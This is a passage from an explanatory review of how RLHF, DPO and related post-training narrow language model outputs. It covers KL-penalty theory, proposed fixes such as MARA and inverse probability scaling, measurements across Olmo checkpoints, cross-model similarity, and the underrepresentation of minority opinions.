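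In a survey of earlier methods, *SAGE* (2026) notes that weakening or replacing the reverse KL penalty can widen the range of solutions but often destabilises training or lowers single-attempt accuracy.

### Collapse between equally good answers

The formula for the optimum cannot explain every case of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally if it was in the right format. Training should have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, yet all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

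Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such collapses to the way training maximises average reward, even without a penalty. A common answer appears in more samples and therefore gets more reinforcement. For a simple model that stores a separate score for each answer, they prove that

rate of change of log(p_A/p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B

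where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the more common one pulls ahead.

The effect can be large. Suppose the model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers the other 70%. If we treat the wrong answers as a single option and follow the equation exactly, the ratio of A to B rises from 2:1 to 5:1 by the time accuracy reaches 90%, and to 14:1 at 99%.

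Sinha and colleagues also show the effect on a grid with two endpoints that earn the same reward. There are 35 paths to one endpoint and 7 to the other. Early in GRPO training, the policy reached both endpoints, but it ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite an entropy bonus (an extra reward for keeping probabilities spread out).

The team calls collapse inevitable, but their equation allows exceptions. Two correct answers that start with exactly equal probabilities do not drift apart, and the drift stops if no wrong answers remain, because every advantage is then zero. A KL penalty also opposes the drift, although it may be too weak to prevent it.

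Maximising average reward does not alone favour one correct answer over many. Dymetman shows that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, every distribution over right answers earns the same average reward. Adding a KL penalty and letting its weight β approach zero selects one of these distributions. It is the reference model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the relative proportions of the right answers unchanged.

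Dymetman argues instead that collapse happens because a real model usually cannot represent this ideal distribution exactly, so it has to trade accuracy against variety. A low β favours accuracy. One toy example compares two imperfect models. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among three right answers. The second is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses. The second model scores better on the KL objective whenever β is below about 0.064, a value within the usual range.

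### Three changes to the objective

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One is entropy, which measures how spread out the model's outputs are. The other is cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely those outputs are under the reference model. In standard training, β sets the weight of both. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α, and each answer's probability becomes proportional to

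π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives standard training. If α is 1 and the reference model favors neither output, an 80/20 preference produces an 80/20 split of outputs. With a β of 0.1, a reference model that did favor one output would have only a weak influence on the split.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), treats every response that scores above a threshold as good. From the good responses in a batch, it selects the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Each good response y then receives the reward

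r(z) + β log[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

The second term gives a bonus to responses that are rare under the reference model. It exactly cancels the reference model's bias, so all good responses are equally probable in the new target. In the algebra and geometry example, geometry would receive a bonus of 0.11 at β = 0.1.

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome occurs in the current group of samples. Common outcomes then no longer get more reinforcement just for being common. Without a KL penalty, training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

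The table applies these methods to two cases, with β = 0.1 wherever there is a KL or cross-entropy penalty.

| Method | 80/20 preference, even reference model | Equal rewards, 75/25 reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL penalty | 99.9999/0.0001 | 75/25 |
| Forward KL penalty | 96.5/3.5 | 75/25 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | 99.9/0.1 | 63/37 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 80/20 | 53/47 |
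| MARA, both answers above the threshold | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Inverse probability scaling | Depends on the reward scale | 50/50 |

Only Soft Preference Learning can represent people in proportion to their numbers. If 20% of people prefer an answer, MARA gives it either half of the responses or, if it falls below the threshold, almost none. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than positions, so an opinion with more acceptable phrasings would get a larger share.

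Inverse probability scaling works better for tasks with right and wrong answers than for preferences. Bradley–Terry rewards of 1.39 and 0 represent the same 80/20 split as rewards of 11.39 and 10, but a model trained with this scaling would give the majority's answer 100% of the time under the first pair and 53% under the second.

### How well the changes work

Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO by training Mistral-7B on conversations. The usual way to get more variety from a DPO model is to raise its sampling temperature, which acts on each token separately. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole responses, so the best ones remain the most likely. When asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept using the same name, and at a temperature of 1.4 it began to produce nonsense. The model trained with Soft Preference Learning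 varied the characters and made far fewer errors.

The team paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature on all nine pairs, and on six of them it beat every sampling method the team tried.

They also tested whether variety helps a model solve mathematics problems when it can make repeated attempts. On hard primary-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It matched DPO's result with 128 attempts after 84. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely solution usually works.

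These gains didn't require proportional representation. In one setting that worked well on mathematics, α was only 1.2 times β. With β = 0.1, a view held by 20% of people would still appear in only about one response in 100,000. Quality declined at much higher values of α, and the best results came from settings between standard training and full proportionality.

Training a model to match preferences proportionally can make its text unreadable. Xiao and colleagues' original method gave entropy a weight of 1 and dropped the reference model, which in theory matches the reward model's preferences exactly. When they trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a score that is lower for more natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model may not score them low enough to exclude them all.

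A revised version that heavily penalized unnatural text reduced the gap between the language model's output probabilities and the reward model's preferences by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B, compared with standard RLHF.

When the task was to choose 1 or 2, the model in many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often while keeping the right format. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. They measured quality with a second reward model that was not used in training.

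| Training | Quality score | Distinct kinds of answer | Spread of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved quality more clearly than variety. The standard errors for the number of distinct answers were about 0.25, so the difference between GRPO and MARA with reverse KL could easily be due to chance. The embeddings of MARA's answers were no more spread out than GRPO's, and both were less spread out than the original model's.

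Sinha and colleagues report larger gains for IPS-GRPO, their version of GRPO with inverse probability scaling. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have many valid solutions, all known in advance. The score is the percentage of valid solutions that appear among a model's samples.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
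| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, the 43.9% was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and the limit on how much the method could boost rare outcomes. The worst combinations scored 17.6%, barely above GRPO.

Both teams also tested their methods on designing drug molecules, using REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, as the baseline. MARA found about 4% more good molecules than REINVENT on each of two tasks at the lower of two quality thresholds. On the harder task at the same threshold, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 good molecules within 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT found one. But GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT found its first 100 good molecules in about 1,400 evaluations on a task with the same name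 and threshold. The two baseline results differ so much that the size of IPS-GRPO's advantage on this task is doubtful.

Inverse probability scaling preserves variety only between outcomes it counts as different. In the grid experiment, IPS-GRPO continued to reach both endpoints but used only a few of the paths to each. The method also requires a way to decide when two responses have the same outcome, which is easy for causal graphs but much harder for two essays about a road toll.

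## How much have model outputs narrowed, and at which stage of training?

Any figure for how much variety model outputs have lost depends on what counts as a difference between two responses. "The council should charge drivers" and "Motorists ought to pay a toll" share no words but take the same position. Adding "not" after "should" in the first sentence reverses its position with a single extra word.

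### Four measures of variety

Researchers measure output diversity by sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing them. The simplest measure is lexical variety, the number of distinct words and short phrases in the responses. Longer texts contain more of these by chance, so the usual version divides the count by the number expected in random text of the same length.

Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. It is 0 when every response has the same embedding.

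A contradiction-based score uses a classifier to estimate the probability that one sentence implies another and the probability that the two contradict. The score is 1 minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. It is 0 when all the responses imply one another, 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct responses. It takes the table of cosine similarities between all n responses, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These numbers sum to 1 and show how the responses spread over independent directions. The score is

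exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen responses with embeddings at right angles to one another score 16.

The table shows three of these measures for the ten answers about the road toll, assuming that answers on the same side are interchangeable and that the classifier is always certain and correct.

| Set of ten answers | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score | Contradiction score |
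|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 4 against, embeddings at right angles | 0.53 | 1.96 | 1.07 |
| 6 for, 4 against, similarity of 0.87 between sides | 0.07 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| 10 for | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The similarity of 0.87 comes from the earlier pair of opposed statements about religion and politics. When embeddings rate opposed statements as this similar, two of the three measures give a real split of opinion almost the same score as unanimity. The Vendi score and the mean distance use the same similarities, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

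Lexical variety can be a poor measure of whether texts differ in content. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports results on a benchmark in which crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then paraphrased one of them five times. On one of the benchmark's tasks, the best cut-off on embedding distance distinguished the different continuations from the paraphrases 85% of the time, while the best cut-off on distinct phrases did so 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

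### The early finding on RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post varied much less than the SFT model's, measured by wording and by embedding distance. A score based on contradictions between summaries showed no meaningful difference.

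They also took one summary of each post and compared them across posts. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied, though by a smaller margin, so it tended to write similar text whatever it was summarising. The reward model alone doesn't explain this, because when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, variety across posts was as high as with plain SFT, or higher.

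Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, reduced both the quality and the variety of the summaries in these experiments. In theory, a higher β should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The models may not have reached the optimum that the theory describes.

The finding did not extend to general instructions, where initial tests found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures suit short texts, and that RLHF models' longer responses distort the comparison. They measured only from SFT onwards, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had removed.

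### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did start from the base model, meaning the model before any post-training. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. The 13 checkpoints have 7 billion parameters each and belong to three lineages:

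- Think models write out their reasoning before answering. They go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages with different data.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The team sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values. They removed the written reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's mean embedding distance.

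| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Averaged over all tasks, 16 responses from the base model had a Vendi score of about 3.4, meaning they were about as diverse as 3.4 completely distinct responses. The score for 16 responses from either final model was about 1.8. The drop in diversity was larger on tasks that allow many good answers.

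| Task | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero, general rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story writing | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Short Python programs | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Primary-school mathematics | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The Think lineage's stories grew more alike even as their vocabulary widened. Their mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while their lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of the rise may reflect the low starting point, because base models often repeat themselves when writing stories.

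The narrower models also wrote better stories, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, which preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. It preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. On primary-school mathematics, the RL-Zero models were right on 50% to 61% of first attempts, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety partly because it changed the model so little.

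### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied responses even if it keeps every good answer. To separate this from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance both among all 16 responses and among only the correct ones. If the second distance also falls, the model's correct responses have become less varied.

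The table gives both measurements for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column shows the fall among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
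| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

So on most of these tasks, more than half of the narrowing occurred among correct answers. The team's own summary gives similar shares for mathematics and HumanEval, a somewhat lower share for IFEval (83%) and a much lower one for MBPP (38%). Another of the team's measurements supports the higher MBPP figure. The average structural distance between correct programs, where 0 means identical, was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

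The HumanEval result is less certain. One set of results gives the base model's success rate as 1.6% and another gives 18%, and either rate leaves few correct programs to compare. More generally, measuring the distance between correct responses requires at least two for the same problem, so the base model's figures come mostly from problems that are easy for it, while the final model's figures also cover harder ones.

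Measuring variety across all responses can be misleading. In the RL-Zero lineage, training one model on programming raised its HumanEval success rate to 66.5%. The distance among all its responses was 0.439, slightly higher than the base model's, but the distance among its correct programs was only 0.071.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that narrowing among correct solutions also reduces the benefit of repeated sampling. On MATH algebra, they compared an RL-Zero model with a Think model whose reasoning they had switched off. Each was right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. A majority vote over 16 attempts added 15 points for RL-Zero, whose correct solutions were twice as varied, and 7 points for the Think model. But a majority vote counts only final answers, so varied correct solutions cannot directly improve the result. RL-Zero's larger gain must come from mistakes that are less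 consistent from one attempt to the next. Varied correct solutions may occur alongside such mistakes without causing the gain.

### Does the data matter more than the method?

The Think and Instruct lineages use the same sequence of methods but lose variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The Think lineage's SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If the two teachers usually answer alike, a model that copies them accurately will also produce a narrow range of answers.

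Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, including several generations of GPT models. Instruct lost less variety (38%), but that figure needs careful interpretation because its SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. On the typical task, Instruct's SFT restored 40% of the variety that the Think stage had removed. SFT therefore narrowed outputs with one dataset and widened them with another, which is good evidence that the data matters.

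This result is weaker evidence about which property of the data matters, because the Instruct examples also left out the written reasoning and added practice at calling software functions. The team's advice to avoid distilling from only one or two teachers is plausible but not directly tested, since no experiment changed only the number of teachers.

They attribute the difference at the DPO stage to how much variety remained after SFT, when the Think model was already so narrow that DPO could remove little. Yet DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining variety and more than a third of Instruct's, so the starting amount cannot account for the whole difference unless variety falls more slowly as it nears some minimum. Both lineages finished with about a third of the base model's variety, which is consistent with such a minimum. The preference data also differed, with Instruct's including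 longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

Another possibility is that writing out the reasoning makes the final answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks, and the answers in mathematics and programming became no more varied. They conclude that skipping the reasoning restored no diversity on any task, but their figures for summaries contradict this.

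| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News, several sentences | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News, one sentence | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

For summaries of Reddit posts, mean embedding distance returned almost to the base model's level. The summaries also got worse, and the share of longer news summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary dropped from 98% to 50%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore consist of poor summaries, but the narrowing on these tasks was not permanently built into the model's weights.

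### Why studies disagree about the stage

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the loss of variety to DPO. The study compared stories written by base and post-trained versions of five models, and the post-trained versions' stories were less varied for all five. For two of the models, OLMo and OLMo 2, it also tested the checkpoints between training stages. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, and DPO caused the steeper drop on two measures that compare the generated stories with human ones. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the last stage of OLMo 2's training, had little effect.

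Khoriaty and colleagues studied the same OLMo 2 checkpoints and found the largest loss of diversity at SFT. They measured how improbable the last of ten responses to a prompt is under a separate base model, given the other nine. A second factor lowers the score for incoherent text, since random characters would otherwise count as highly varied. The first set of prompts below contains general instructions, and the second comes from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many possible answers.

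| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about 76% of the total fall on general instructions and 63% on NoveltyBench. The two teams tested the same models, so their disagreement must come from how they tested them, not from differences in training data.

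They measured different things. Recall, one of the two measures behind the DPO result, is the share of human stories that fall inside at least one of the spheres drawn around each generated story in embedding space. A model's responses can become more predictable from one another and still cover most of the region that human stories occupy. SFT may make responses more predictable in this way, while DPO may shrink the region they cover. The other measure, MAUVE, also compares generated and human text, but Peeperkorn and colleagues note that it falls both when stories are repetitive and when they are badly written, so it doesn't separate variety from quality.

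The prompts differed too. Base models often produce repetitive text or something other than a story, so Peeperkorn and colleagues began each of the 50 stories per prompt with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. These openings added some variety at every training stage and may have hidden part of the variety lost in SFT. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten responses to exactly the same prompt.

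Prompt formatting also changes between the base model and the SFT model. A base model receives plain text, while a post-trained model usually receives its prompt inside a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the reply. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that the template alone made post-trained models' outputs less varied. If a study uses the template only for post-trained models, the loss of variety it attributes to SFT will include the template's effect.

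*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished responses, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. This is another reason to expect conflicting answers about which stage narrows outputs.

Across the OLMo families, both SFT and DPO can cause large losses of diversity, and which causes the larger loss depends on the SFT data, the prompts and the measure. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually changes diversity little by comparison. One exception is on GSM8K, where the final stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's embedding distance, after DPO had added 21%.

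### Similar answers from different models

Developers rarely publish the intermediate stages of commercial models, so outsiders can only measure how varied the finished models' outputs are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Hivemind* using Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended queries they extracted from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 58% of the queries ask for creative content, and 15% ask for ideas.

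They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these queries and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1, sampling at each step from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to a query exceeded 0.8.

The team then tried min-p sampling, which is meant to allow more variety without producing nonsense. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's, here a tenth, so more tokens remain when the model is unsure. This let the team raise the temperature to 2. Very high similarities became less common, but 61% of similarities were still above 0.8 and 81% were above 0.7. A user could therefore recover only part of the missing variety by changing the sampling settings.

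Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical mottos.

In another example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Plotted in two dimensions, the 1,250 answers formed a large group around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. A two-dimensional plot can hide smaller differences, so the researchers also looked for the 50 most similar answers to each query among all the models' answers. If every model had its own style, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

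The similarity between models limits what a user can gain by consulting several of them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues could not establish its cause because developers keep their training data private. They suggest two explanations: shared data sources and training on text from other models. The Olmo 3 results make the second more plausible, since models that learn from the same few teacher models would probably resemble one another.

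The similarity figures are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. The team reports that randomly paired answers from the whole collection always had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but offers this range only as a guide to the scale. Most such pairs answer different queries, so they differ in topic as well as content. Two metaphors about time will be closer than a metaphor about time and a description of a phone case. A fair baseline would compare different people's answers to the same query, as Peeperkorn and colleagues did with stories.

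A score above 0.8 doesn't prove that answers make the same point, since opposed statements can score as high. *Artificial Hivemind* describes how alike the answers of finished models are, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed. The models named in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures describe an earlier generation of assistants.

### Ratings from 25 people per response

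A reward model should give about equal scores to equally good answers to a query. To test this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with unusually many per item. For each of 50 queries, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses. People often disagreed, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over every option.

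The team compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, scores from four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each response. All three kinds of score followed the human averages less closely for responses of similar quality, and for responses people disagreed about, than for the full set. The result held when the team selected these subsets in other ways.

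Part of this decline would occur even with a good judge, because selecting responses with nearly equal ratings lowers the correlation for any imperfect score. Similarly, a scale accurate to a kilogram ranks a mixed group of adults almost perfectly but ranks people who all weigh about 70 kilograms much less reliably.

Disagreement also makes the human average less precise. If 25 ratings are split almost evenly between 1 and 5, their average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, compared with zero if the ratings are unanimous. The earlier tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are stronger evidence that reward models miss disagreement, because they measured directly whether the models' scores were closer together on disputed pairs.

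## Whose views disappear when answers are averaged?

Output diversity alone doesn't show whose views a model has lost, because a model can phrase one opinion in many ways. A model can also give the same paragraph word for word every time and still present two positions, if that paragraph fairly covers both sides of a debate over a road toll.

A fall in diversity can overstate the loss of opinions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the apparent fall in diversity in open-ended question answering to two changes. Post-trained models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful text, and they write longer responses that each cover points the base model would spread over several samples. To judge whether those longer responses include enough views, researchers need a standard for what a model should do when people disagree.

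### Three ideals of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three such standards:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives every reasonable answer to a question, either as a set of responses or in one response that combines them. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
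- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value, when a user asks for it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

The first suits advice, the second suits customisation, and the third suits simulations of a public. A model may not be able to satisfy all three at once.

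*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the ideals with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its hypothetical population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. The table applies the ideals to five possible models. Its last column gives the total variation distance, the share of responses that would have to change for the model to match the population.

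| What the model does | Views in one response | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Always argues for broad expansion | 1 of 3 | 0.50 |
| Always argues for exemptions | 1 of 3 | 0.70 |
| Follows the KL optimum at β = 0.1 | 1 of 3 | 0.49 |
| Samples the views 50/30/20 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Sets out all three views every time | 3 of 3 | – |

Training on majority-vote labels produces the result in the first row. A centroid reward could produce the second, because exemptions lie between the other two views. This compromise is further from the population than the majority's answer. The third row assumes a reference model that gives all three views equally often. The view of the 20% then appears in about one response in 10,000.

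A model that samples answers in proportion to how many people hold each view meets the distributional ideal, but a user who asks once still sees only one view. A response that sets out all three views meets the Overton ideal, but it isn't one of the survey's options, so the distance measure doesn't apply to it.

The table has no column for steerability because default answers don't show it. In Wu and Bodhwani's test, a researcher would tell the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, then check whether its answer coherently follows that priority. A model that always argues for broad expansion by default might still pass.

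The distance can be small even when the model drops a view entirely. If people split 70/20/10 and the model's answers split 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Coverage can also mislead, since a response could include all three views on car-free streets and add seven that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of a response's views that people support, which would be 30% in that case.

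Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well responses from eight models covered the views of 1,208 American participants on 60 questions. Participants rated how well each response represented their own view, so a passing mention was not enough. The researchers grouped participants by opinion and calculated the share of groups that each response represented adequately. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means every group felt represented. DeepSeek V3, released in late 2024, scored highest, and newer models may do better. But these scores make it unlikely that longer responses made up for all the lost variety.

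Coverage of different views also depends on what information the model has about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks free-form answers from real people into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's response includes. Coverage fell systematically once the model had information about the user's own belief.

### What opinion surveys show

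*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine early models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and compared the probabilities the models gave each option with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but did not reproduce the disagreement within those groups. Asking models to answer as a member of a particular group usually made their answers slightly more representative of that group, but the improvement was similar for most groups, so the gaps between well and badly represented groups remained.

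Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of base models and their post-trained versions with those of human respondents on a global opinion survey, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for a perfect match. Post-training increased Gemma 7B's distance from American respondents from 0.36 to 0.52, and Llama 2 13B's from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26.

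Those models are obsolete, but recent work finds similar narrowing within groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models consistently overestimate how many members of a subgroup hold its most common opinion. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), models asked the same question in separate calls mostly gave the most probable answer, often with little or no variation.

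Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or reduce the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds that models exaggerate them. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but among simulated respondents they explained 60% to 69%. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that models often give very similar answers when imitating groups that disagree widely in human data.

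Replacing each group's range of opinions with its majority answer could produce both results, as a calculation for two equally large groups shows.

| Share who agree with a statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities on opposite sides: real | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Majorities on opposite sides: simulated | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Majorities on the same side: real | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
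| Majorities on the same side: simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

In the first case, group membership explains 4% of the real variation and all of the simulated variation. In the second, a large real difference disappears. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different questions.

The first case would also pass a check against the national total, since half the population agrees in both the real and simulated data. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme example, in which a model reverses two groups' opinions and still matches the total perfectly.

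*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) finds that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones and less varied within each party. Adding randomness to the answers did not fix this, but giving simulated members of the same party stable differences from one another helped. The tests covered three American political surveys, and the method's advantage at its chosen settings was statistically significant in only one of six comparisons.

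Narrowing can be reduced. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) compares methods of simulating answers to two questions from the World Values Survey. Several existing methods produced answers concentrated on a few options, while the paper's new method came closer to the spread of real answers.

### Majority labels for hate speech

Averaging can remove a view before training begins. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on almost half of the training posts, but developers usually train on the majority's label.

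Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) divided annotators only over whether they were hateful or offensive. In the other 57.4%, at least one annotator considered the post normal. The team's significance test shows that disagreement was more common on offensive posts (68%) than on hateful (51%) or normal ones (36%), but it does not assess whether 42.6% is unusually high.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. One learned from majority labels and another from the annotators' vote shares. The third learned to make separate predictions for each of 106 annotators, then averaged them.

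| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence in hateful/offensive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

The test partly creates the accuracy gap, because it counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the majority label. On a 2–1 split, a randomly chosen annotator would match that label 67% of the time. The classifiers agreed with a minority annotator on about 30% of disputed posts, close to the 33% expected from a random annotator. The classifier trained on majority labels did clearer harm by giving contested posts a single label with high confidence. Modelling annotators individually reduced that confidence, but averaging their predictions at the end mixed their views again.

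To look for signs of careless reading, the team also compared the words that annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of pairs who chose different labels for a disputed hateful/offensive post, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words, so misreading probably doesn't explain every dispute. But with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the data can't show whether the dissenter had different values, read the post in an unusual way or made a mistake.

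### Can a prompt bring back the other view?

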